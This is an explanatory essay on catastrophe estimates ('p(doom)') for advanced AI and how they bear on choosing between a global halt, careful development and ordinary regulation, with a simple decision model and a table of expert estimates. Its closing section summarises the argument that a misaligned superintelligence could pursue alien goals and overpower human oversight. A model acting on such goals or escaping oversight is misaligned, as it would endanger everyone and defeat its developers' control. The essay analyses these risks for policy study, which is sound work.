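# Halting AI or developing it carefully: how the choice depends on the level of catastrophic risk

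## Catastrophe estimates and the three strategies tied to them

Several companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are trying to build AI systems that outdo people at most intellectual work. A system that far exceeds human ability in all areas is usually called superintelligence. Some AI researchers think superintelligence could end human civilisation. People who follow the subject often ask one another for their p(doom), or catastrophe estimate, which is the probability they give to advanced AI causing human extinction or a comparably bad and permanent outcome. By September 2026 the term was "suddenly mainstream" (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, had just written on X that he saw a more than 10 percent chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade.

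People in the debate often claim that the right strategy depends on how likely catastrophe is. In their view, if catastrophe is nearly certain, the world should halt development. If it is moderately likely, people who care about safety should be among those building the most capable systems. If it is unlikely, the sort of regulation that governments already apply to other technologies is enough. This claim treats the catastrophe estimate as one well-defined quantity, like the chance of rain tomorrow, but people who give the same figure often mean quite different things by it.

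### What a catastrophe estimate measures

Estimates of p(doom) are not calculated from past cases, because there are none. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, describes p(doom) as shorthand for a best guess. He quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who told CNN that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling". Hinton's own figure is 10 to 20 percent. Harford recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by tying their forecasts to something measurable, setting a deadline, and waiting. This method works poorly for a forecast that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to confirm it. Tetlock is now part of a project that also covers smaller AI disasters, from a thousand deaths upward, which survivors could count.

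An estimate is a degree of belief, but different estimates can concern different events. Scribner points out that some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Lists of p(doom) figures give 10 to 25 percent for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. A treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), quotes his description of the event as "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". In a BBC interview of September 2026, Hinton accepted 10 percent as a reasonable figure for AI killing all humans within a decade, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. His figure falls within Amodei's range, but Amodei's wording also covers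 catastrophes from which civilisation could recover.

Then there is the matter of whether anyone builds the thing. An unconditional estimate is roughly a product:

P(catastrophe) = P(superintelligence is built) × P(catastrophe, if it is built)

A person's estimate of catastrophic risk is roughly the chance that superintelligence is built multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if built. This is approximate because weaker AI might cause a catastrophe too. Suppose one person is 95 percent sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, but sees an even chance that governments will prevent it from being built. Her estimate is 0.5 × 0.95, or about 48 percent. Her neighbour is certain that superintelligence will be built and thinks there is a 48 percent chance that it would kill everyone, so his estimate is also 48 percent. She has every reason to work for a halt, but he may well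 prefer to make superintelligence less likely to cause a catastrophe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, make a purely conditional claim. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states one condition, and International Business Times adds another that is part of the argument, that the builders use present methods. Summarising the book as "p(doom) of 99 percent" omits both conditions.

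Estimates also depend heavily on the period they cover and on how fast AI improves. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of the people alive within five years. If progress up to 2030 is slow, so that AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid, and AI matches or surpasses the best people at mental and physical tasks, the median estimates for those dates are 1, 5 and 10 percent. The AI forecasters in the project that Harford describes consider a catastrophe with about a billion deaths and give similar estimates, below 0.5 percent by 2030 and below 5 percent by 2050.

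A figure for "the next decade", like Hubinger's, cannot be compared directly with one for 2100. If the danger stayed constant, a risk of 10 percent per decade would compound to about 54 percent by the end of the century. But if most of the danger falls in the few years around the arrival of superintelligence, and those years come soon, the two figures could be nearly the same.

Estimates also depend on assumptions about what governments and companies will do. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to assess risks under two policies. Under business as usual, the experts saw at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years in 18 of 24 risk areas. Under "pragmatic mitigations," only five areas stayed above 10 percent. These results show how much an estimate can depend on the assumed policy, but they are no guide to p(doom), because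 the study's bar for "catastrophic" is far below extinction (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses).

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard. The survey adapted a question about extinction or severe disempowerment from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, adding the word "unimpeded" in brackets. The audience's median answer was about 50 percent, compared with 5 percent for the AI researchers. Much of that gap surely comes from who attends such an event, and the paper names self-selection as a likely cause, along with the two years of AI progress between the surveys. But the added word also builds a policy assumption into the question, because it rules out futures in which somebody intervenes.

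People who give low figures may be counting on governments to ban or curb AI. A reader's comment under Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* argues that some optimistic forecasts must already allow for this. It is a mistake to cite such a forecast as a reason against regulation, because the forecast is low partly because it expects regulation.

Choosing a strategy requires an estimate of the baseline risk, the probability of catastrophe if AI gets only ordinary regulation and no special safety effort. Published figures seldom give this probability. Many are all-things-considered guesses that already account for whatever preventive efforts the speaker expects.

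### Three strategies and three risk levels

A global halt is an internationally agreed and verified stop to developing more capable AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that the halt must include every relevant company and government.

Careful development means that safety-focused people or companies build frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day, to make those systems and the rest of the industry safer. Anthropic is the standard example. Ordinary regulation means the tools governments use for other technologies: audits, liability, disclosure, and rules for particular sectors such as medicine or finance.

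The strategies can overlap. A company may practise careful development while lobbying for a treaty, and ordinary regulation would still apply to existing products during a halt. The strategies differ most in how they treat frontier development. A halt stops it, careful development lets it continue with safety-minded people in the lead, and ordinary regulation largely leaves its pace and who leads it to the market.

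The common claim pairs each strategy with a level of baseline risk. "Very high" means about 80 percent and above, "moderate" means about 5 to 50 percent, and "low" means a few percent or less. These boundaries are conventions. "Moderate" could just as well start at 3 percent, and someone whose estimate rises from 4 to 6 percent has no reason to switch strategies abruptly.

Estimates between 50 and 80 percent belong to no level, because people disagree about what follows from them. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI Futures Project, put the chance of catastrophe on the current path at 70 percent in July 2026, according to the Substack writer gcoleman86 in *The OpenAI Whistleblower Who Puts The Odds Of Human Extinction At Seventy Percent*. His group's proposal doesn't fit neatly into either neighbouring strategy. Under it, the United States and China would agree by 2029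 to full transparency about frontier development and would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

The three-way division has a clear precedent in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023). Anthropic writes that even the near-future behaviour of AI systems is very hard to predict, and that the difficulty of making advanced AI safe could lie anywhere "on the spectrum from very easy to impossible". It then divides the spectrum into three parts and gives itself a different job in each.

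In the optimistic scenarios, existing techniques are already largely good enough. Anthropic names two: reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they prefer, and Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using a written set of principles. If these mostly work, a catastrophic safety failure is very unlikely whatever Anthropic does, and the main dangers are larger versions of familiar ones, such as deliberate misuse, widespread automation and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic's role would be modest. Its research would bring useful applications sooner, and it might turn to helping policymakers with the structural problems.

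In the intermediate scenarios, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a substantial scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic expects safety research to make the most difference here. The company's role would be to identify the dangers and to find and spread safe ways of training powerful systems. In "medium-easy" cases, steadily improving methods like Constitutional AI helps a great deal. In "medium-hard" cases, the most promising approach may be mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what the computations inside a neural network are doing.

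In the pessimistic scenarios, AI safety is essentially unsolvable. People cannot control a system that is broadly more capable than they are, so they must not build one. Anthropic, which itself develops frontier AI, wrote in 2023 that it would then gather evidence that safety techniques cannot prevent disaster and warn the world's institutions so that they could stop the development of dangerous AI. For a "near-pessimistic" case, the company foresees a concerted research effort while AI progress is halted. It also warns that the worst scenarios may look like the best ones until very powerful systems exist, and it assumes that the worst may be true until there is sufficient evidence that it is not.

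All three scenarios describe how difficult alignment might be, meaning how hard it is to make very capable AI reliably do what its developers intend. Anthropic attaches no probabilities to them. In later debate, people often treat the scenarios as probability estimates, restating "pessimistic scenario" as "p(doom) above 80 percent" and "intermediate" as "p(doom) of 10 or 20 percent".

Using a catastrophe estimate in place of alignment difficulty loses some information. Alignment difficulty is a fact about the world, though nobody knows it yet. A catastrophe estimate is one person's belief, averaged over the difficulties they think possible and the ways people might respond. Suppose someone gives each of the three scenarios a one-in-three chance and puts the risk in them at 1, 20 and 95 percent. Their estimate comes to about 39 percent, well inside the moderate band. But they see only a one-in-three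 chance that alignment difficulty is intermediate, and an equal chance that careful development is hopeless.

The probability of catastrophe also depends on factors other than the difficulty of alignment. Catastrophe could be unlikely even if alignment were impossible, provided every government understood this and enforced a halt. Someone who thinks alignment is easy might still give a high estimate because she fears that a small group would use perfectly obedient AI to seize power permanently.

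### Alexander's two camps

In his September 2025 review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander divides AI safety into two camps. Most people in the field, himself included, are incrementalists, who see perhaps a "5 or 15 or 30 percent" chance that AI turns against humanity in a catastrophic way. He says their strategy is to keep AI companies honest and transparent, help responsible companies like Anthropic stay in the race, and study how AI systems come to have goals. They would decide what to do next once the dangerous systems are closer and the threat is easier to understand.

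The other camp is MIRI. Alexander finds MIRI cagey about its p(doom), which he puts at around 95 to 99 percent. MIRI wants to ban all AI capabilities research now and resume it only in some distant future when the prospects look better. According to Alexander, it regards the incrementalists' measures as hopelessly inadequate to the danger. His own p(doom) is below 25 percent, but he grants that MIRI's proposal is proportionate to its assumptions.

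The range of 95 to 99 percent is Alexander's reading of MIRI, not MIRI's own figure, though *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, lists Yudkowsky at more than 95 percent. More important, Alexander's two camps differ in other beliefs besides the number. MIRI doubts that any warning will arrive that makes the danger clear and action easy. The incrementalists think that AI is coming whether anyone likes it or not, and that too much delay probably has dangers of its own. Without those beliefs, an estimate of 30 percent might easily support a ban.

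The Astral Codex Ten review includes no low-risk camp. The case for ordinary regulation comes from elsewhere, and two computer scientists whose views inform it, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, decline to give any probability of catastrophe, even a low one. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they reposted in 2026, they argue that such estimates "launder vague intuitions and fears" into something that looks like measurement. If they announced an 80 percent chance of aliens landing within ten years, they write, people would ask for the evidence. They argue that a government must likewise be able to explain burdensome restrictions to the public, and that it can't do so with a probability that has no validated method behind it.

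The common claim therefore has more than one source. Its three levels match Anthropic's scenarios of difficulty, and the percentages for two of them match Alexander's camps. For the remaining level, a leading argument is that nobody should quote percentages.

### Current estimates

AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, provides the broadest recent figures. It conducted its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the median estimated probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment as 10 percent, up from 5 percent in 2023, and the mean as 18.3 percent. About one in ten of those invited replied, and researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less in the venues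 AI Impacts sampled from.

Other recent figures come from people who are better informed but less typical, because they are closer to the frontier or have thought longer about the danger. Palisade Research, a non-profit, filmed interviews with current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Czech site SMARTmania reports in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* that Palisade found them through its own contacts and says they are not a representative sample. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 researchers and experts in the Nordic countries a narrower question, and Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises their replies.

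| Who | When | Estimate | Outcome and conditions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median expert on a forecasting panel | May–June 2026 | 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid | AI catastrophe kills more than 10% of people within five years; by 2100 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI researchers (median) | December 2024 | 10% | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Portfolio |
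| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans within a decade | Harford |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | SMARTmania |
| Geoffrey Hinton | August 2026 | 10–20% | p(doom), with no definition or period | Scribner |
| Scott Alexander | September 2025 | Below 25% | p(doom), with no definition or period | Astral Codex Ten |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly OpenAI and Google DeepMind | 2026 | About 50% | Human extinction | SMARTmania |
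| Three mathematics professors at Chalmers, Gothenburg | 2026 | 60–80% | Extinction or comparable permanent loss of control before 2050 | Omni |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | July 2026 | 70% | Extinction or something close to it, on the current path | gcoleman86 |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | In a report of September 2026 | 99.99% | p(doom), with no definition or period | Scribner |

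Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, is at the opposite end of the range from Yampolskiy. He calls every such figure a wild guess and thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at under 0.01 percent.

People who agree on a definition and a date still give very different estimates, so the different conditions do not fully explain this spread. Everyone in the Nordic poll had the same definition and the same 2050 deadline, but their replies ranged from "low" to 80 percent, and some refused to give an estimate. Hanania gives the quartiles of the larger AI Impacts survey as 1, 10 and 25 percent, so the middle half of its responses stretches from the low band well into the moderate one. An estimate of 80 percent or more lies far outside that range.

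## How an estimate could decide between the strategies

Two governments that agree the baseline risk of catastrophe is 60 percent may still choose different strategies if one thinks a global halt is achievable and the other thinks it is hopeless. The estimate measures only the size of the risk. To choose a strategy, a government also needs some idea of how much each one would reduce that risk and what its drawbacks would be.

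### A model of the three strategies

Let d be the baseline risk, and count losses in units of one catastrophe, so that a loss of 0.1 is as bad as a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The expected losses are then:

- Ordinary regulation: d
- Careful development: (1 − e)d + c
- Pushing for a global halt: s(hd + k) + (1 − s)d

Under ordinary regulation, the world faces the full baseline risk, d. Careful development removes a share of that risk, e, but does some harm, c, perhaps by adding another competitor to the race. A push for a halt succeeds with probability s. If it succeeds, a share of the risk, h, remains, and the world loses k from the delay. If it fails, the risk is still d.

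A successful halt leaves some risk because it may not last and may not cover everyone. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander considers what could go wrong with a deal between the United States and China to slow AI down. The deal might collapse, as arms control treaties have. A country might train a dangerous system on the roughly 1.5 percent of existing chips that inspectors fail to trace. Or chips and algorithms might improve until such a system needs only modest hardware. All of these risks count toward h. The harm from delay, k, includes cures that arrive later and the wars and pandemics that a safe superintelligence might have prevented. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* also weighs the benefit of preventing such wars and pandemics against the danger of deploying a superintelligence.

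Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers below are illustrative. Writing assumptions down can still help people who disagree. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a decades-long dispute in California among oil companies, environmental groups, fishermen and public agencies. With an explicit model, the discussion turned to specific assumptions and options, and 20 of the 22 organisations then agreed on the same plan.

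In this example, careful development removes a fifth of the risk (e = 0.2), and its drawbacks are as bad as a 1 percent chance of catastrophe (c = 0.01). The push for a halt has a 30 percent chance of success (s = 0.3). A successful halt leaves a fifth of the risk (h = 0.2), and the delay is as bad as a 10 percent chance of catastrophe (k = 0.1). With these values, the loss is 0.8d + 0.01 from careful development and 0.76d + 0.03 from pushing for a halt.

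Careful development is better than ordinary regulation when the risk it removes, 0.2d, exceeds the loss it causes, 0.01, which happens when d is above 5 percent. Pushing for a halt is better than careful development when the further risk it removes, 0.04d, exceeds the further loss it causes, 0.02, which happens when d is above 50 percent. Each of the three strategies is therefore best over some range of d, and these ranges roughly match the common claim.

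| Baseline risk | Loss under ordinary regulation | Loss under careful development | Loss when pushing for a halt | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.020 | 0.026 | 0.045 | Ordinary regulation |
| 20% | 0.200 | 0.170 | 0.182 | Careful development |
| 80% | 0.800 | 0.650 | 0.638 | Push for a halt |

At 80 percent, pushing for a halt is better by only 0.012, so a small change in the other numbers could reverse the choice. If the chance of success were 20 percent instead of 30, with everything else unchanged, pushing for a halt would have a loss of 0.84d + 0.02, which exceeds the loss from careful development at every value of d. Even someone certain of catastrophe should then prefer careful development, with a loss of 0.81 against 0.86.

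If s stays at 0.2 but careful development removes only 5 percent of the risk, careful development beats ordinary regulation only when the baseline risk is above 20 percent. The push for a halt beats both above 12.5 percent, so careful development is never the best choice. As the baseline risk rises, the best choice changes directly from ordinary regulation to the push for a halt, at a level of risk that counts as moderate in the common claim.

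### When a halt can overtake careful development

On average, a push for a halt removes a share s(1 − h) of the baseline risk and costs sk. Careful development removes e and costs c. The push is therefore better when

s(1 − h)d − sk > ed − c

Suppose that the push has the higher expected cost, as it does in all three examples. It can then win at high risk only if s(1 − h) is greater than e, because otherwise it costs more and removes no more risk. When the condition holds, the two strategies are equally good at

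d = (sk − c) / (s(1 − h) − e)

This crossing must also lie below 100 percent. With e = 0.2 and h = 0.2, a 26 percent chance of success satisfies s(1 − h) > e, but the crossing is at 200 percent, so a halt is never the better choice. With these values, the chance of success has to exceed about 27 percent. The crossing then falls quickly as s rises, from 75 percent when s = 0.28 to 50 percent when s = 0.3 and 25 percent when s = 0.4. Two people with the same catastrophe estimate could therefore disagree about a halt because one puts its chance of success at 28 percent and the other at 40 percent.

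Careful development beats ordinary regulation when d is above c/e. A halt beats ordinary regulation when d is above k/(1 − h), whatever the halt's chance of success. If the second threshold is lower, careful development is never the best strategy. The three-way pattern, with careful development best at middle levels of risk, therefore depends on the level of risk and also on how much risk each strategy removes and what it costs, which a catastrophe estimate alone does not include.

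Kokotajlo has supplied some of these estimates for his group's plan to delay superintelligence until 2040. The plan is a verified slowdown rather than a complete stop, but the formula still applies. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarising a July 2026 podcast interview with him, report that his group sees a 5 to 20 percent chance of the plan or something like it happening. Even if it does, Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 percent, compared with 70 percent on the current path, so about a fifth of the risk would remain.

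With the illustrative values of c and k, careful development would match a push for this plan if it removed about 5 percent of the risk when s is 5 percent, or about 14 percent when s is 20 percent. People who accept all of Kokotajlo's figures could therefore choose either strategy, depending on how much risk they expect careful developers to remove. The comparison also favors the push, because Kokotajlo's group is forecasting whether such a deal will happen at all, whereas s should be only the probability that the push adds.

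### Whether a high estimate means that safety work achieves little

So far d and e have varied independently, but a defender of the common claim can object that they are linked. People usually give very high estimates because they think alignment is very difficult. If they are right, safety-minded developers will not remove much of the risk, so a high d is evidence of a low e.

Published estimates give this objection some support. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position* sorts them by people's reasons. The groups range from people who believe external control is enough to people who believe alignment is unsolvable and doom is nearly certain. *Different senses of alignment by default* bases its policy advice directly on how tractable alignment is. If a concerted effort can solve alignment, the paper recommends funding technical research, regulating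 frontier development and reforming liability law.

The objection makes a large difference in the model. If e equals 0.3(1 − d), careful development removes 27 percent of the risk when d is 10 percent, but only 3 percent when d is 90 percent. With s still at 0.2, careful development is now best once d reaches about 3.5 percent, and the halt is best from about 53 percent. When e was fixed at 0.2, the halt was never the best choice at this value of s. The common claim holds again because the catastrophe estimate now also measures how much safety work can achieve.

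An estimate of d is a poor guide to choosing between the strategies if the danger comes from human carelessness. Seth Herd, who writes about alignment, argues in *MIRI's communications strategy, with the public and with us* that people underrate how much of MIRI's pessimism rests on the weaknesses of people and institutions. He says MIRI's leaders have sometimes said that alignment might be fairly easy and that people would still have a very good chance of botching it. In such a world, d is high because rival teams cut corners and discover problems too late, but a developer who does the work properly could still remove much of the risk.

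*The current bottleneck is political will*, a post by the head of the think tank CeSIA, gives some evidence for this. It quotes Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who thinks about 40 known measures, none especially hard, would probably deal with much of the problem, but who now doubts that companies have the time or willingness to adopt them. The post also cites ratings by the organisation SaferAI, in which Anthropic has the highest score, 35 percent. A company that adopted the best practices of all its competitors would score 59 percent.

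These figures suggest that companies are leaving much of the available safety work undone, though a score for company practices can't be converted into a share of risk removed. They also weaken the case for careful development. The post concludes that competition keeps companies from adopting the measures voluntarily, and that governments must therefore enforce them. If so, e is small even though the technical problem is manageable.

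A high estimate can also come from fear of how people would use obedient AI. Herd worries that the AI's owners would use it against one another until striking first seemed like the least bad option. Better alignment does little to reduce that danger, so e is low even if alignment is easy.

If alignment is difficult, the case for a halt can also weaken. A temporary halt lowers the risk only if people make AI safer in the meantime. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo says that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. But he told Rodriguez that a decade probably wouldn't be enough if only humans did the research. His plan relies on large numbers of AI researchers, and it allows the pause to continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Without a provision of this kind, the evidence that makes e small also moves h toward 1.

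In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who can have a dangerous operation now or wait for a better surgeon and risk dying first. In his model, people face a constant risk of death until superintelligence arrives, and safety research gradually lowers the chance that its launch kills everyone.

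If that chance is low at the start, the model favours launching almost at once. Higher initial risk generally justifies a longer wait, but the best delay also depends on the speed of safety research, so an estimate of the risk alone cannot settle the choice. A short wait is enough if research is very fast. The model also favours an early launch if research is very slow, because waiting then gains little. It recommends the longest delays when progress is slow but still worth waiting for. It recommends never launching only when the initial risk is extremely high and safety research makes almost no progress.

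### The level of risk or the change in it

Some writers go further and argue that the exact level of risk barely matters. The pseudonymous author harsimony makes this case in *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. According to harsimony, even a 1 percent chance of catastrophe this century would make AI the most important existential risk. A more precise estimate between 1 and 99 percent would not change which projects to fund, harsimony argues, because people should try as many as they can, and quickly. In the post, harsimony challenges readers to name a project they would fund at 90 percent but not at 10.

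In the model, harsimony is right if the costs c and k are negligible next to a catastrophe. Careful development then saves ed and the push for a halt saves s(1 − h)d. Both are proportional to d, so the better choice is the same whether the risk is 1 percent or 99 percent. Someone who counts all the future generations that extinction would prevent comes close to this case, since a few decades of delay are a tiny loss by comparison. In the earlier example with all three regimes, cutting both costs to a tenth moves the boundaries from 5 and 50 percent to 0.5 and 5 percent.

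Delay looks very harmful to someone who counts only people alive today. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, many of whom a successful superintelligence might save. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average and would have about 1,400 if AI cured ageing. Immediate launch then gives them a longer expected life than never launching if the risk of universal death is below about 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years to their lives, the limit falls to one third, a difference due entirely to the assumed benefit of success. When he posted the paper on LessWrong, Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the numbers, and he left the perspective of minimising existential risk for future work.

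Carl Shulman, who works on setting priorities among risks, disagreed with harsimony in the comments. He wrote that he would happily take robust, widely credible estimates over billions of dollars for risk reduction. His main reason is that an estimate can show whether an action helps or harms. A government considering a race to build advanced AI must compare the harm a rival could do by building it first with the risk that its own system causes a catastrophe. Racing may be sensible if the risk of an accident is small enough, but it is reckless if that risk is large. Companies make the same comparison when deciding how long to delay a product for safety tests.

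Harsimony replied that a 1 percent chance of extinction should be enough to make everyone very cautious. That is an argument about how institutions should behave, while Shulman's point is about what they will do when caution means giving something up. But Shulman didn't say at what figure the decision changes. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* is a request for such a figure, with a made-up example of a useful answer: race below 2 percent, refuse to race above 10, and treat racing as a last resort in between. The post reports finding no published thresholds of this kind. When the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised his estimate from about 5 percent to more than 10, his main point was still that the risk was disturbingly substantial, which the lower figure would also have supported.

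A commenter on *Don't focus on updating P doom*, a post that urges people to discuss concrete mechanisms and policies instead of whether the latest news changes their estimate, gave a different answer. He agreed that the number gets too much attention, but said he would act very differently if his own were below 20 percent, because such worlds have different bottlenecks. He also finds that he can quickly tell from people's estimates which considerations they have and which they are missing. On this view, an estimate guides action mainly by indicating what kind of problem AI poses, and it is useful only if that indication is reliable.

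In the discussion with Shulman, harsimony also suggested that the achievable change in risk is what counts. The argument is that lowering the risk from 10 to 1 percent and lowering it from 99 to 90 percent each make the future ten times more valuable in expectation. This is true only of the second change, which raises the chance of survival from 1 to 10 percent. The first raises it from 90 to 99 percent, a gain of only a tenth. Still, each change removes nine percentage points of risk, and a point is worth the same at any level when losses are counted in catastrophes. The level affects how hard those points are to remove, because going from 10 to 1 percent means removing nine tenths of the danger, while going from 99 to 90 percent means removing about a tenth.

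The CeSIA post defends the view that the level of risk matters. It discusses a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, who wants strong intervention, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, who fears that hasty rules would lock in bad policy and distrusts the government that would enforce them. The post attributes their disagreement mainly to Ball's low p(doom), and argues that if the risk of an AI takeover is about 50%, doing nothing is far more dangerous than adopting bad rules.

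The model partly supports this. If a successful halt removes four fifths of the risk and d is 50 percent, the damage from the halt would have to be as bad as a 40 percent chance of catastrophe to cancel the benefit. If d is 5 percent, damage equivalent to a 4 percent chance would be enough. But Ball's distrust of government is also a belief about h, the share of the risk that would remain if government ran the halt. If he thinks officials would run it badly enough to leave most of the risk, a higher estimate of d might not change his mind.

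Herd had a similar exchange with a critic after writing that if alignment is very hard, humanity must shut AI development down or probably die, and that if it is easier, people should mainly work on alignment. The critic answered that someone with a high p(doom) might still think government involvement would make things worse, while someone with a low or moderate p(doom) might favour it because it would end the race between companies and lower the risk further. The critic added that views on intervention should also depend on how cautious the industry can be and whether governments will come to understand alignment. These examples correspond to different values of s, h and e at the same d. Herd conceded that the case for government involvement was much more complicated than p(doom), but he still wanted the field to agree on a strategy, because otherwise the message that spreads most easily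 will determine the strategy.

Herd suggested a compromise in which people work hard on alignment and also slow progress as much as they can. In the model, doing both does better than either strategy alone when the risk is high. With the values from the table and a baseline risk of 80 percent, the loss is 0.536 for both together, compared with 0.638 for the push for a halt alone and 0.650 for careful development alone. Careful development lowers the risk if the push fails, and a successful halt lowers it further. Adding the push to careful development is worthwhile when the baseline risk is above about 17 percent, whatever the push's chance of success, as long as a failed push does no harm. That assumption may be optimistic. Herd worries that people who argue for a shutdown and people who argue that alignment is achievable cancel out each other's messages, which would give everyone else an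 excuse to ignore both.

### Who is choosing

The model compares strategies for the whole world, but no single decision-maker chooses for everyone. Only governments acting together could halt AI globally. The slowdown in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, Kokotajlo's plan, depends on decisive action by the American and Chinese governments. A government can also intervene at home in ways that no company can. Herd argues in *Seth Herd's Shortform* that governments needn't build advanced AI to control it, because they have a monopoly on force. A reader of *AI 2040* complains that the scenario leaves out an obvious possibility, that the US government takes over the AI companies.

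For the American president or the Chinese leadership, s is therefore partly a decision and not only a forecast, although each depends on the other's answer. The same treaty could also have a high k for Washington and a low or even negative one for Beijing. Alexander points out that China is behind in the race, so an enforced tie would favour it. The United States would be giving up a lead.

A company can stop its own work but not its rivals'. If they carry on as before, the world loses whatever the company's safety work would have contributed, and the risk goes back toward d. A company that believes d is 90 percent may therefore think its real choice is between developing AI carefully and leaving the field to others. It can support a treaty but cannot establish one alone. The company also earns money from building AI, which gives it a motive to overrate e and underrate c.

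An individual can change s or e only very slightly, so the useful comparison for a researcher or donor is between small improvements in each. With the illustrative values of h and k, raising e by one percentage point does as much good as raising s by about 3.3 points when d is 20 percent, and by about 1.5 points when d is 80 percent. A higher estimate of d therefore makes work toward a halt more attractive, but a person's skills could easily outweigh a difference of that size. Kokotajlo recommends that people who understand hardware build devices for verifying a treaty. An engineer who can do this may do more good by working toward a halt than by doing safety research inside a company, even at a moderate estimate of d. The CeSIA post argues that advocates can raise s too, and objects to plans that treat political will as fixed. It counts about 3.6 researchers for every advocate in American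 AI governance, which suggests that an additional advocate might achieve more than an additional researcher, though the ratio doesn't measure what either achieves.

People also have different personal stakes in the timing. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, those who are old, ill or poor should want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. But older people may not want it sooner if other things are not equal. Haggstrom is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

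## Very high risk and the case for a global halt

If the baseline risk is 95 percent and careful development removes a fifth of it, the chance of catastrophe is still 76 percent. Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best-known case for a halt, think that more responsible companies and more safety research would hardly change the outcome. In their view, people will survive only if nobody builds superintelligence.

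### Why only a halt would help

Engineers build a modern AI system by running a training process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the system performs well, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will do in a new situation. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) explains why Yudkowsky and Soares think this leads to human extinction. In their view, training a system to succeed also trains it to pursue goals, and these can end up far from what the developers wanted, just as evolution favoured survival and reproduction but left people craving ice cream. They argue that a superintelligence with alien goals would have little reason to keep people alive. It could think thousands of times faster than humans and invent weapons they couldn't anticipate, so humans would lose any conflict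 with it.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) breaks the argument for very high risk into four claims: current techniques can produce superintelligence; the result will not be aligned with human survival; it will overpower human oversight; and the first lethal failure will be final, with no usable warning beforehand. The argument needs all four to be true. If each has a 90 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 66 percent. For that chance to reach 80 percent, each claim needs a chance of about 95 percent.

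Barrett and colleagues point out that the case for a treaty also requires showing that a treaty is the best way to avert the catastrophe and that governments must enact it now. They find that the book argues for these two claims "far less fully".

Kraus doubts that the book has established even the first part. Evolution had no engineers who could pause it, run tests and make changes, so it may be a poor guide to what training produces. A misaligned system might fail to take over if companies guarded their models better and used other AI systems to monitor it. Before superintelligence arrives, job losses, scams or attacks with AI-designed weapons could alarm the public enough to bring in regulation, and today's systems might help researchers align the next ones.

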